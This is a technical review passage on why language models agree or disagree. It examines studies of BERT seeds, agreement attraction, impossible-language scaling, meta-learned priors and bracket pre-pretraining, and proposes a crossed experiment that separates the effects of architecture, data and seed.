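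On new examples of the same kind, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples. Two models with this accuracy would agree on about 72% if their errors were independent and evenly divided between the two wrong labels. All 100 models got the same 526 of the 9,815 examples wrong, although some of those are arguably mislabeled.

The models were much less alike on sentence pairs for which a shortcut and the correct rule give different answers. Models can often do well on this task by assuming that one sentence follows from another if all its words appear in the other. This shortcut fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", because the second doesn't follow from the first. Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. The model at 0% accepted every pair and the model at 66% accepted about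 a third, so they gave the same answer only 34% of the time.

On passive sentences, however, the same 100 models were almost unanimous. They nearly always labeled "The student stopped the doctor" as following from "The student was stopped by the doctor". Accuracy ranged from 0% to 4%, so any two models must have given the same wrong answer on at least 92% of these pairs.

This unanimity is weak evidence for an effect of architecture, because the models also shared their training examples and most of their starting weights. The disagreement on the other pairs is more informative, since it shows that models can share all of these things and still give different answers. This disagreement could understate how much models usually vary. McCoy, Min and Linzen suspect that models would differ even more if each had gone through BERT's initial training separately.

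They suggest that training has many equally good end points, and that small accidents determine which one a model reaches. A stronger inductive bias would favor some end points and so make the models more alike. This account fits a later finding by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), that the runs that used syntax and the runs that relied on the shortcut lie in separate basins. This means that gradually changing the weights of one kind of model into those of the other would take it through a region where it performs worse.

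### Agreement on natural text

Michaelov and colleagues varied the architecture while holding the world and the data fixed, and their models' log-probabilities on ordinary text were closely correlated. But the BERT results show that models can agree on 93% of ordinary examples and only 34% of a particular kind. A high correlation over tens of thousands of words could hide similar disagreement on a rare construction.

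In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of Mamba-130m and a small transformer, Pythia-70m, rather than their answers. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, each ideally corresponding to one recognizable concept, such as web addresses. They ran both models on the same 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each of Mamba's 12,288 features, they looked for the Pythia feature that was active on the most similar set of tokens.

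They report that 99.98% of Mamba's features are strongly aligned with a feature in Pythia, and conclude that the structure of language shapes these features more than architecture does. However, they count two features as strongly aligned if their overlap is above 0.35, where overlap is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. The highest overlap for any pair was 0.41, so even the best-matched features were active together on fewer than half of the tokens that activated either.

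Nagaraj and colleagues chose the threshold after looking at the results, and they acknowledge that they had no baseline for chance. A baseline matters because the overlap expected by chance depends heavily on how often the features are active. Two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens would have an overlap of 0.33, while two that are each active on 1% would have an overlap of 0.005. The paper does not report how often the features were active. Each Mamba feature could also match any of 32,768 Pythia features, which makes a good match by chance more likely.

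Nagaraj and colleagues compare two models with different architectures on the same test text, but they don't specify the training data, so they can't separate the effect of language in general from that of a shared corpus. Two models with similar features could also use them differently and give different answers.

*Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) makes the opposite comparison, between models that share the basic transformer design but not their training data, using a well-known human error. In "The key to the cabinets were rusty", the verb should be "was", but people read "were" faster than they do in "The key to the cabinet were rusty". The plural "cabinets" seems to make the wrong verb more acceptable, which is called agreement attraction. The paper tests whether 11 transformers from the GPT, Bloom, XGLM and Gemma-3 families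 show the same effect in their surprisal at the verb.

In all 11 models, a plural noun in a prepositional phrase like "to the cabinets" reduced the surprisal of the wrong verb, by 2.4 bits on average. With relative clauses, as in "The marines who the officer want to promote", the XGLM models did not show this effect, though most of the others did. The models differed even more on the correct version, "The marines who the officer wants to promote". Compared with the singular "marine", the plural raised the surprisal of "wants" in some models, lowered it in others and had no clear effect in the rest.

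The models' surprisals at the verb were still highly correlated, at 0.77 or more for the prepositional phrases and 0.68 or more for the relative clauses. Much of this correlation probably reflects the difference between right and wrong verbs, which averaged more than 5 bits and which any competent model should detect. The smaller effect of the extra noun is a better test of whether the models share a bias, and they often disagreed on it, so the transformer design doesn't determine how a model responds to these sentences.

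Models from the same family gave more consistent predictions, which shared training data could explain. But models in a family also tend to share details of their design and training, and von der Malsburg and Padó consider it nearly impossible to separate architecture from training in models like these. They also suggest that transformers may show agreement attraction only because people make such errors in writing. In that case, the unanimous result on prepositional phrases would come from errors common in all the models' training text, and an LSTM trained on the same text might well show the effect too.

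## Checking whether the bias survives scale and pretraining

Most of the networks described so far learned from 100 million words or fewer, and some from a single example, while commercial models learn from trillions. More text should weaken a bias on questions that the text settles, but not on questions it leaves open.

### Priors and evidence

Suppose two learners estimate how often a coin lands heads. Learner A starts as if it had already seen 8 heads and 2 tails, and learner B as if it had seen 2 heads and 8 tails. These imaginary tosses represent the learner's prior, its belief before seeing any evidence. Each learner's estimate is the share of heads among all its tosses, real and imaginary. The coin actually lands heads 60% of the time, and both learners see the same real tosses.

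| Real tosses | Heads | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

After 10,000 tosses the learners agree, even though they started with opposite priors. They agree because they observed the same coin, so we can't infer anything about their priors from their agreement.

Suppose there is a second coin that nobody has tossed. If the learners treat the coins as unrelated, A's estimate for it stays at 0.80 and B's at 0.20, however often they see the first coin tossed. A third learner with A's prior would agree with A about the second coin, and both could be wrong. A coin that accounts for one toss in 1,000 falls between these two cases. After 10,000 tosses, the learners have seen it only 10 times. If it landed heads 6 times, their estimates are still as far apart as 0.70 and 0.40. A rare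 grammatical construction is like this coin, because even a huge corpus may contain few examples of it.

Networks are less orderly than these learners. A network's bias depends partly on its starting weights and on when training stops. Some biases are also too rigid for any evidence to change, such as the bias of a learner that can only fit straight lines.

### Altered English in larger models

*Scaling Makes It Possible* compares GPT-2 with two families of larger models, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, on the altered versions of English that Kallini and colleagues devised. The table shows two of these. The fixed shuffle reorders the words in the same way for all sentences of the same length, and the random shuffle uses a new order for every sentence. The gap is the percentage by which a model's perplexity on the altered text exceeds its perplexity on normal text.

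| Model | Parameters | Perplexity on normal text | Gap, fixed shuffle | Gap, random shuffle | Fixed as a share of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | 23.24 | 58.3% | 83.9% | 75% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 4.58 | 39.3% | 88.2% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 4.40 | 36.6% | 91.8% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 2.71 | 21.8% | 33.6% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 2.64 | 22.3% | 35.2% | 67% |
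| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 2.59 | 22.4% | 36.7% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 2.49 | 22.5% | 39.4% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 2.47 | 17.0% | 39.3% | 47% |

For the fixed shuffle, the gap falls from 58.3% in GPT-2 to 36.6% in the larger Llama model and 17.0% in the largest Qwen model. The researchers conclude that large models can master an impossible language if its rule is reversible, because they rely more on meaning and less on grammar than small models do.

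The gap for the random shuffle does not shrink with model size in either family. The researchers attribute this to random shuffling destroying part of the meaning. A simpler explanation is that shuffling raises the entropy floor, which larger models cannot lower.

Model size alone does not explain why the gap falls for the fixed shuffle. In the Qwen family, the gap stays near 22% from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters and drops only at 14 billion. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model has a gap of 36.6%, which is larger than the gap for Qwen at both the same size (22.4%) and 0.5 billion parameters.

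The models also differed greatly in prior training. Before the researchers fine-tuned them on altered English, the Llama models had been trained on about 9 trillion tokens and the Qwen models on about 18 trillion. The paper does not say whether its GPT-2 started from random weights. It lists 1 to 3 billion training tokens for this model, which would fit about ten passes through BabyLM's 100 million words. Kallini and colleagues trained their GPT-2 models from random weights for about that long, so this one probably started that way too.

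If GPT-2 was trained from scratch, altered English was the first language it learned, while Llama and Qwen had already been trained on normal English. That earlier training could help them with the fixed shuffle, because a shuffled sentence about dogs still contains words that tend to occur with "dog". It could also hinder them, because the word order differs from what they were trained on. The comparison doesn't separate these effects from each other or from the effect of size.

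In the GPT-2 results, the gap is 32.9% for the language that puts a marker four words after the verb, but Kallini and colleagues found hardly any difference in perplexity between this language and its control.

### Why the perplexities are not comparable

The three families divide text into different tokens, and perplexity is an average over tokens. A tokenizer that splits words into more pieces lowers the average, because some of the extra pieces are easy to guess from the ones before them. Llama and Qwen may also have been pretrained on some of the test text, since BabyLM includes published books and Wikipedia articles.

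Qwen's perplexities on the random shuffle, between 3.44 and 3.62, also seem too low. Nine different tokens in random order have a perplexity of at least 4.1, even for a model given the nine tokens in advance. Scores this low are possible only if the test sentences are very short, around seven tokens or fewer, or if the average includes tokens that are easy to predict, such as padding added to make all the sequences equally long. Including easy tokens would make all of Qwen's gaps look smaller than they are.

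Comparing the two shuffles within each model avoids some of these problems. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, divides the increase in average surprisal from the fixed shuffle by the increase from the random shuffle. This ratio would be 0% for a model that handled the fixed orders as well as normal English, and about 100% for one that treated them as random. Completely predictable tokens dilute both increases equally, so they don't affect the ratio.

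By this measure, larger models do learn the fixed orders better. The share falls from 52% to 48% in the Llama family and from 68% to 47% in the Qwen family. Even the largest model is only about halfway to handling the fixed shuffle as well as normal English. The families also still differ, since the 1-billion-parameter Llama model does better than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The results don't test architecture either, because all three families are transformers. To isolate size, researchers would have to train one design from random weights at several sizes, using the same text and tokenizer. To isolate pretraining, they could fine-tune Llama's released weights on altered English and compare the result with an identical network trained from random weights.

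In another experiment, the researchers changed only the optimizer for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its perplexity on fully reversed English fell from 5.07 to 4.81, below the 5.00 it reached on normal English with the ordinary optimizer. They present this as better performance than on natural language, but they report no result for normal English with the new optimizer, which might also have improved.

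### Giving a network a bias through its starting weights

Pretraining may change how a model learns altered English, and training can also create a bias that an observer might attribute to architecture. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) deliberately gave LSTMs a bias towards languages with short definitions, such as "one or more copies of AB".

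Their method is a form of meta-learning, in which a network practises learning many different tasks:

1. A program picks an artificial language at random, with simpler languages more likely.
2. It copies the network and trains the copy on some strings from the language.
3. It tests the copy on other strings from the same language.
4. It uses the copy's errors to adjust the original network's weights, so that the next copy will learn such a language better.

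After thousands of repetitions, the original's weights are a good starting point for learning simple languages. McCoy and Griffiths then compared this prior-trained network with a standard network of the same architecture on 56 languages that neither had seen. Both networks learned each language by the same procedure. The prior-trained network needed only slightly more examples than a Bayesian program with a built-in preference for simple languages, while the standard network needed about ten times as many as the program.

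They also trained both kinds of network on up to 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children. On the whole corpus, the prior-trained network's perplexity was 19.67 and the standard network's was 19.75. On half of it, the figures were 22.7 and 23.4. The difference was largest for small networks trained on one thirty-second of the corpus, where the figures were 51.2 and 57.4.

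More data thus weakened the effect of the bias, as in the coin example, though not always. Large networks trained on very little English also gained little. McCoy and Griffiths suggest that a large network needs a certain amount of English before a bias learned from languages of at most ten symbols becomes useful.

Even after training on the whole corpus, the prior-trained network was usually better at sentences with many repeated phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". This difference barely affected perplexity on ordinary text, because few test sentences depend on such patterns.

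Architecture still affected how well the method worked. McCoy and Griffiths found that it was less effective in transformers than in LSTMs, probably because LSTMs are better at some of the operations that define these languages.

### Whether good starting weights amount to a prior

Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, object that the method does not create a prior. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the evidence throughout learning. The prior-trained network only starts from favourable weights, and its later training does not reward it for preferring simple languages.

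Well and colleagues tested one of McCoy and Griffiths' 40 published networks. The original procedure stops after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues trained the network for about 50 passes, it fit its training strings better and new strings worse, especially in languages where few test strings had appeared in training. A Bayesian learner would normally resist this overfitting.

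The network also failed to learn an exact counting rule. In one of the languages, each string is some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 *a*'s, the network correctly predicted the end of strings with up to 38 *a*'s, but predicted it too early for longer strings. With 100,000 training strings, it was correct only up to 45 *a*'s. The Bayesian program learned the rule for any length, and an LSTM can in principle represent it.

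Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) also call McCoy and Griffiths' conclusion premature. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, they argue that meta-learning gives networks useful internal mechanisms instead of a prior for simplicity.

Even if these objections are right, two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same examples, still generalized differently because of their starting weights. This report counts that as a difference in inductive bias, whether or not the bias is Bayesian. But the objections do suggest that such a bias may be less durable than one built into the architecture, since longer training can undo the advantage of good starting weights.

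### Training on brackets before text

A simpler way to supply a bias is to train a model briefly on an artificial language before it sees any natural text, which researchers call pre-pretraining. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, tested four artificial languages on transformers with 160 million parameters:

| Language | Example |
|---|---|
| Nested brackets of one type | ((())) |
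| Nested brackets of many types | ([{}]) |
| Brackets of many types that may cross | ([{])} |
| A sequence followed by its copy | 123123 |

They expected the best language to be hierarchical, like natural language, and to be one that transformers can learn well enough to handle strings longer than those in training. In theory, transformers should learn crossing brackets more reliably than nested brackets of many types, because checking crossing brackets only requires a separate count for each type.

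Crossing brackets did work best. Models trained on them for 500 steps and then on web text for 10,000 steps predicted web text better than models that spent the first 500 steps on web text too. Nested brackets of many types came second, while random strings made the models worse. Too much bracket training was also harmful.

All four languages improved the models' accuracy on BLiMP, the set of English sentence pairs that Janarthan and colleagues used, but additional web text did not. With crossing brackets, a model with 1 billion parameters needed 33% fewer total training tokens to reach a given performance. The parts of the network that had learned to match brackets remained important for English grammar, so Hu and colleagues concluded that the models had acquired a bias towards grammatical structure.

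### The benefit at larger scale

The model with 1 billion parameters was trained on only 1.6 billion tokens, so the advantage might have disappeared with more training. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, using transformers with 500 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 100 billion tokens. They used four mixtures of training text, three of which included code and mathematics.

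The advantage persisted when models first trained on 500 steps of crossing brackets were then trained on 21 billion tokens of text. Their average score across ten tests of reading, science and common sense was higher than that of models without bracket training by 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. On one mixture, a 3-billion-parameter model with bracket training scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the same model without it scored 62.0 after 84 billion. At 7 billion parameters, the average advantage was smaller, at 0.6 points.

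The improvement in grammar did not replicate. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared models with and without bracket training in 12 combinations of size and text mixture. BLiMP accuracy rose in nine, but the gain exceeded the usual variation between checkpoints in only one. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points for the smallest model trained on web text alone, the setting closest to the earlier study.

The models improved more reliably at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a passage, with gains in all 12 combinations. In seven, the gain exceeded the variation between checkpoints. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore think that bracket training teaches models to find a particular earlier item, since closing a bracket requires finding the one that opened it.

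Two other tasks support their explanation. In one, each row of symbols follows from the previous row by a fixed rule. This task has no grammar, but predicting a symbol requires looking up particular positions in the previous row. Training on it helped about as much as training on brackets. In the other task, the model removes duplicates from a list, which only requires checking whether each item has appeared before. Training on this task lowered the average test score by 7.2 points.

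The explanation fits less well in the longest runs. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared models at 14 points during these runs. Average test scores improved at all 14, but repetition of the noun list improved at only 10. After 100 billion tokens of web text, for instance, bracket training had raised the average score by 1.6 points but made repetition slightly worse. They ran most configurations only once, so some of the variation may be due to the random seed.

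The effects of 500 steps of training were still measurable after 100 billion tokens, which is important for agreement between models. Someone who compared the finished models without knowing their history might attribute the difference to architecture, even though their architectures were identical. Conversely, if two developers used different architectures but both began training with brackets, their models might share a bias that neither architecture would have produced. Neither study compared the models' individual answers, so the effect on agreement is unknown.

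### Odd sentences and ungrammatical ones

Researchers can also look for biases in finished models by measuring the probabilities they give to unusual sentences. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, did this with eight pretrained models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used 50 sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending of each in four ways:

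- an equally normal but less common phrase, such as "cold beer"
- an ungrammatical word order, "water cold"
- an odd but possible meaning, "cold tears"
- a meaning that makes no sense, "cold laptops"

Leivada and colleagues predicted that if probabilities reflect a model's knowledge of grammar, the ungrammatical "water cold" would get the lowest probability. All eight models gave it a lower probability than the normal phrases, but they gave "cold laptops" an even lower one. For seven of the eight, the probabilities of "water cold" and "cold tears" did not differ significantly. They conclude that a low probability doesn't show that a sentence violates the grammar a model has learned.

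This shows that other things can matter more to the models than grammatical word order, not that they lack a preference for it, since they all preferred "cold water" to "water cold". We also can't learn much about impossible languages from this test, because putting the adjective after the noun is wrong in English but normal in several other languages, such as Spanish. The models are multilingual, so they have probably seen text in languages with this order.

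Leivada and colleagues acknowledge that this exposure may have made the ungrammatical phrases less surprising to the models. If so, an apparently weak bias may partly reflect what the models learned from other languages. "Water cold" might be more surprising to a model with the same architecture trained only on English.

All eight models gave the nonsensical endings a lower probability than the ungrammatical ones, but this is weak evidence of a shared bias. People rarely write about drinking laptops, so any good model of ordinary text should give such phrases a low probability. The models are also not all independent, since three belong to the Qwen family, including one that DeepSeek trained further.

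### Applying small-model results to frontier models

A bias in a small transformer is a reason to look for the same bias in frontier models, the most capable current ones. The coin example suggests testing them on questions for which even trillions of words provide little evidence, such as how a rare construction works or how a newly invented rule applies to a case its examples don't cover. Frontier models should agree on common constructions because their training text provides enough evidence to learn the answer, so we can learn little about architecture from that agreement.

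Small models don't show how strong a bias will be in a larger one. The fixed-shuffle results suggest that some difficulties shrink with scale, but the models differed in too many ways to say how quickly. A bias may also change direction, since even the studies of GPT-2 disagree about whether reversed English is harder than normal English.

Small models can help explain a bias that researchers have already found in frontier models. If small transformers trained from random weights on unrelated text show the bias, and small LSTMs trained the same way do not, architecture becomes a more plausible cause. If the small transformers do not show it, the frontier models may have acquired it from their training text or the order of that text, or the bias may appear only in larger networks.

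Developers also train frontier models to follow instructions after the models have learned to predict text. The small-model experiments leave out this stage, which can make models more alike. In Goel and colleagues' comparison, the instruction-tuned versions of the Falcon transformer and Llama agreed more than the base versions did. Both models are transformers before and after this training, so their shared architecture alone can't explain the increase.

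## Varying world, data and architecture in one experiment

No published study appears to have measured the three causes of agreement together by training networks for every combination of grammar, training sample and architecture and comparing their errors. White and Cotterell came close, but they trained only one network per combination and had no common test set for networks trained on different samples.

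Other studies contain parts of such an experiment. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) describes four small models, two for each of two generated corpora, but all four have the same architecture. *Morphological Inflection* (2023) covers several languages, types of model and ways of drawing the training sample, with five random samples for each combination. It reports how accurately the models predicted word forms, such as "swam" from "swim", but accuracy doesn't show whether two models got the same words wrong.

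### A crossed design

The design below is a proposal that combines methods from earlier studies.

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| World | 4 grammars with the same vocabulary and different word orders |
| Data | 4 samples from each grammar with no sentences in common, 2 of them containing the same planted falsehood |
| Architecture | Transformer, LSTM and Mamba |
| Seed | 10 for each combination of the above |

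This makes 4 × 4 × 3 × 10 = 480 networks. El-Naggar and colleagues needed about 150 hours on graphics processors for their 864 small networks, so 480 of similar size would take about 83 hours, plus the time to tune them.

The planted falsehood is a pattern absent from the grammar. Suppose that in the grammar, "red" is equally likely to describe any noun. In two of the samples, the experimenter replaces most of the nouns after "red" with "dog". Networks trained on either sample should then give "dog" too high a probability after "red", whatever their architecture. The two samples share the falsehood but no sentences, like separate web pages that repeat the same mistake. The falsehood also tests the method, because if the analysis misses a data effect whose size is known, it can't be trusted to detect others.

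The experimenter uses switches to create the different word orders, so each test sentence has an equivalent in every grammar. The experimenter tests all the networks for one grammar on the same sentences, none of which appear in their training data. The test should include long sentences, rare constructions and cases where the training examples allow more than one answer. Every network starts from random weights, because pretraining could give it a bias unrelated to its architecture.

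### The true probability of the next word

To find a network's errors, the experimenter has to know the right probabilities. In a PCFG, the probability of a next word is the probability that a sentence begins with the words so far plus that word, divided by the probability that a sentence begins with the words so far. A very small grammar shows the calculation:

| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| A sentence is a noun and an intransitive verb | 0.5 |
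| A sentence is a noun, a transitive verb and a noun | 0.5 |
| A noun is "dogs" / "cats" | 0.6 / 0.4 |
| An intransitive verb is "sleep" / "follow" | 0.8 / 0.2 |
| A transitive verb is "chase" / "follow" | 0.4 / 0.6 |

After "dogs follow", the probability of "cats" comes from three steps:

1. A sentence can begin with "dogs follow" in two ways. With the intransitive verb, the probability is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06. With the transitive verb, it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18. The total is 0.24.
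2. Only the transitive verb allows "cats" to come next, so the probability that a sentence begins with "dogs follow cats" is 0.18 × 0.4 = 0.072.
3. Dividing 0.072 by 0.24 gives 0.30.

In the same way, the probability of "dogs" is 0.45 and the probability that the sentence ends is 0.25.

A larger grammar usually has rules that can apply repeatedly, such as one that puts a noun phrase inside another noun phrase, so there are infinitely many sentences whose probabilities must be added up. Stolcke's (1995) algorithm finds the total without listing the sentences. *Transparency at the Source* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) applied it to a grammar of 2.5 million rules derived from 500,000 parsed sentences from books. The calculation was so slow that they obtained the true next-word probabilities for only 1,100 tokens. It is much easier for grammars with a few dozen rules and a few hundred words.

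### Why accurate models agree

Two models that are both close to the truth must also be close to each other, even if they have nothing else in common. Total variation distance measures how far apart two models' predictions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any word or set of words, so it is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions that don't overlap.

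A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits this distance. If the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to a model is *e* nats, the total variation distance between the truth and the model is at most √(*e*/2). The distance between two such models can't exceed the distance from one to the truth plus the distance from the truth to the other:

√(*e*/2) + √(*e*/2) = √(2*e*)

If *e* is 0.02, the two models can differ by at most 0.2. When *e* is an average over many contexts, the same limit applies to the average distance.

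This agreement is weak evidence of shared bias, because models with opposite errors can also give similar probabilities. For example, suppose one model gives a fair coin a 0.6 probability of landing heads and another gives it 0.4. Each has a divergence of about 0.02 from the truth. Their errors are +0.1 and −0.1, so their probabilities differ by only 0.2.

The same thing happens with realistic models. Jumelet and Zuidema trained small versions of GPT-2 and OPT, two transformers that predict the next word, on 7.5 million sentences from their grammar. The lowest achievable perplexity on the 1,100 tokens was 183.1. GPT-2 reached 192.8 and OPT 194.2, about 0.05 and 0.06 nats per token above that minimum. By the inequality, their predictions can differ by at most about 0.33 on average.

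GPT-2's log-probabilities accounted for 97.0% of the variation in the true ones, and OPT's for 96.7%. Two sets of predictions this accurate must have a correlation of at least 0.94 with each other, even if their remaining errors are exactly opposite. The correlation would be about 0.97 if the errors were unrelated and almost 1 if they were the same. Accuracy alone could therefore explain the correlations of 0.93 or more that Michaelov and colleagues found between transformers, Mamba and RWKV models.

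Accuracy may even make models' internal workings similar. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, measured how much attention 67 models give each token of a document. On average, a model's attention profile correlated at 0.87 with the combined profile of the others on the same document, and at 0.02 with their combined profile on a different document. Maiorca and colleagues proved that if models respond smoothly to small changes in their input, those with nearly the same next-word probabilities must also depend on the input in similar ways. Among models that share a tokenizer, those with more similar predictions also had more similar attention profiles.

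They also tested Mamba and RWKV models, which have no attention, by measuring how strongly each input token affects the output. These measurements matched the other models' attention profiles about as well as a transformer's attention profile did. Similar internal measurements therefore don't require a similar architecture.

### Comparing errors instead of answers

A residual is the model's log-probability for a word minus the true log-probability. It is positive when the model gives the word too high a probability and negative when it gives it too low a one. The table shows what three imaginary networks might predict after "dogs follow", with residuals in brackets.

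| Next word | Truth | Transformer 1 | Transformer 2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 0.30 | 0.25 (−0.18) | 0.25 (−0.18) | 0.35 (+0.15) |
| dogs | 0.45 | 0.45 (0) | 0.40 (−0.12) | 0.45 (0) |
| end of sentence | 0.25 | 0.30 (+0.18) | 0.35 (+0.34) | 0.20 (−0.22) |

All three networks assign the highest probability to "dogs" as the next word, so a count of matching answers would show perfect agreement. But both transformers overestimate the probability that the sentence ends there, while the LSTM underestimates it.

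The experimenter would collect residuals from thousands of contexts and correlate them for each pair of networks. A few badly underestimated rare words can dominate the correlation, because a network that gives a word a hundredth of its true probability has a residual of −4.6, however rare the word is. A rank correlation is less sensitive to such large residuals.

Suppose the average correlations for the samples without a planted falsehood were as follows. These numbers are invented, and the two networks in each pair have different seeds.

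| | Same sample | Different sample |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Different architecture | 0.25 | 0.10 |

In the simplest interpretation, each residual is the sum of four independent parts: one common to all the networks, one that depends on the architecture, one that depends on the sample, and one that depends on the seed. If the residuals have a variance of 1, the correlation between two networks' residuals equals the total variance of the parts they share.

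Networks that share neither architecture nor sample have a correlation of 0.10, which is the common part. Sharing only an architecture raises the correlation to 0.45, so architecture contributes 0.35. Sharing only a sample raises it to 0.25, so the data contribute 0.15. These three parts add up to the 0.60 in the table. The remaining 0.40 comes from the seed.

These results could help someone choose a second network to check a transformer against. If the second network were another transformer trained on the same sample, the correlation between their errors would be 0.60. Training that second transformer on a new sample would reduce the correlation only to 0.45, while using an LSTM trained on the original sample would reduce it to 0.25.

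The world does not appear in the table because subtracting the truth removes its direct effect. The experimenter can estimate that effect by comparing the correlations before and after the subtraction. The experimenter can also use the four grammars to test whether a bias depends on the world. If two transformers trained on different word orders make similar errors on equivalent sentences, the bias is not specific to either grammar.

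### What all the networks have in common

The common 0.10 could have several sources. All the networks learn by predicting the next word, which may bias them all toward local patterns. They may also share an optimizer or a tokenizer. A construction that is rare in the grammar will be rare in every sample, so any learner might underestimate its probability.

Mistakes in calculating the true probabilities would also increase this part, because each one shifts every network's residual in the same direction. For example, Jumelet and Zuidema kept only sentences of 6 to 25 words. If an experimenter did this but calculated the true probabilities from the unrestricted grammar, every network that had learned its training text correctly would seem to underrate the chance that a sentence ends after three words.

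### When the contributions do not add up

In the invented table, the correlation for networks that share both architecture and sample is 0.60, as expected if the two contribute separately (0.45 + 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.60). If it were 0.80 instead, the additional 0.20 would come from the combination of architecture and sample, not from their separate contributions. This could happen if one sample contained a misleading pattern that only transformers learn.

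Averages can also hide differences between architectures. If a study tests only transformers and LSTMs, an average correlation of 0.45 for "same architecture, different sample" could mean 0.45 for both, or 0.80 for transformers and 0.10 for LSTMs. An architecture whose results vary more from seed to seed will also have lower correlations in every comparison, even if its systematic errors are as large as another's. Reporting each pair of architectures separately, with covariances as well as correlations, would reveal both problems.

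### Training settings that look like architecture

If all the transformers in the experiment use one learning rate and all the LSTMs use another, the 0.35 attributed to architecture includes any effect of the learning rate. In *On the Effect of Hyperparameters in Language Modeling for Computational Linguistics*, Ning, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated three earlier studies while varying hyperparameters, the settings an experimenter chooses before training, such as the learning rate or the amount of dropout. They kept these settings within a practical range, yet modest changes altered some of the qualitative conclusions and reversed the ranking of models.

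One of the three was Kuribayashi and colleagues' study of limited memory and common word orders, and Kuribayashi is also one of Ning's co-authors. El-Naggar and colleagues took their settings for the transformer, the LSTM and the simple recurrent network directly from that study, although they used different languages and sentence lengths. Their 2025 comparison of the three designs may therefore depend on settings that suited some designs better than others.

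Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared LSTMs with newer recurrent designs that had reportedly outperformed them. When they controlled the hyperparameters properly, the LSTMs did better. Wiemerslage, Gorman and Wense (2024), in *Quantifying the Hyperparameter Sensitivity of Neural Networks for Character-level Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, found that transformers were slightly more sensitive than LSTMs to hyperparameters overall, though not to batch size. Using the same settings for LSTMs and transformers may therefore put transformers at a disadvantage.

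Tuning each architecture once may not be enough either. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) reports that the best learning rate changes with the distribution of the training text. The crossed design therefore needs the same amount of tuning for each combination of grammar and architecture. The experimenter should then retrain some networks with other settings that work nearly as well. If two transformers make similar errors only when their learning rates match, the learning rate is part of the cause of that similarity.

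*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports such a check for a result on a synthetic language. The researchers varied the learning rate, the number of layers and the batch size one at a time, with ten seeds for each setting, and the effect persisted. The check did not cover combinations of changes, such as a higher learning rate with more layers.

### Size and the number of runs

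A difference in size can also be mistaken for a difference in architecture. To avoid this, Melis and colleagues gave each architecture the same number of parameters. But models with equal numbers of parameters aren't necessarily equally capable, so it would be better to train each architecture at two or three sizes. If a small transformer's errors are more like a small LSTM's than a large transformer's, size matters more than architecture.

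With too few runs, a chance result can look like a bias. Three seeds give three pairs of networks for each combination, while ten give 45. But the 45 pairs are not independent, because one unusual network affects nine of them. To estimate the uncertainty, the experimenter should therefore repeatedly resample the networks, rather than the pairs, and recalculate the averages.

The number of training samples matters as well as the number of seeds. In the *Morphological Inflection* study, with the larger training sets, the gap between the best and worst results from five random training samples averaged 4.41 percentage points for Arabic and 8.38 for English. With only one sample per grammar, a researcher could mistake a peculiarity of that sample for a property of the grammar or the architecture.

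### Tokens, floors and training time

Tokenizers can create shared errors too, because two models that split a word the same way may find the same piece hard to predict. In *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on versions of ten European languages with increasingly irregular word order. How much the irregularity hurt the models depended strongly on the language's vocabulary of words and word fragments. The usual division into languages with free and fixed word order did not explain the differences.

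In an artificial language, every word can be a single token, so no word has to be split. If the experiment needs split words, the experimenter can sum the log-probabilities of each word's pieces before calculating the residual, and repeat part of the experiment with another tokenizer. If a correlation disappears when the two networks use different tokenizers, it probably came from the shared tokenizer.

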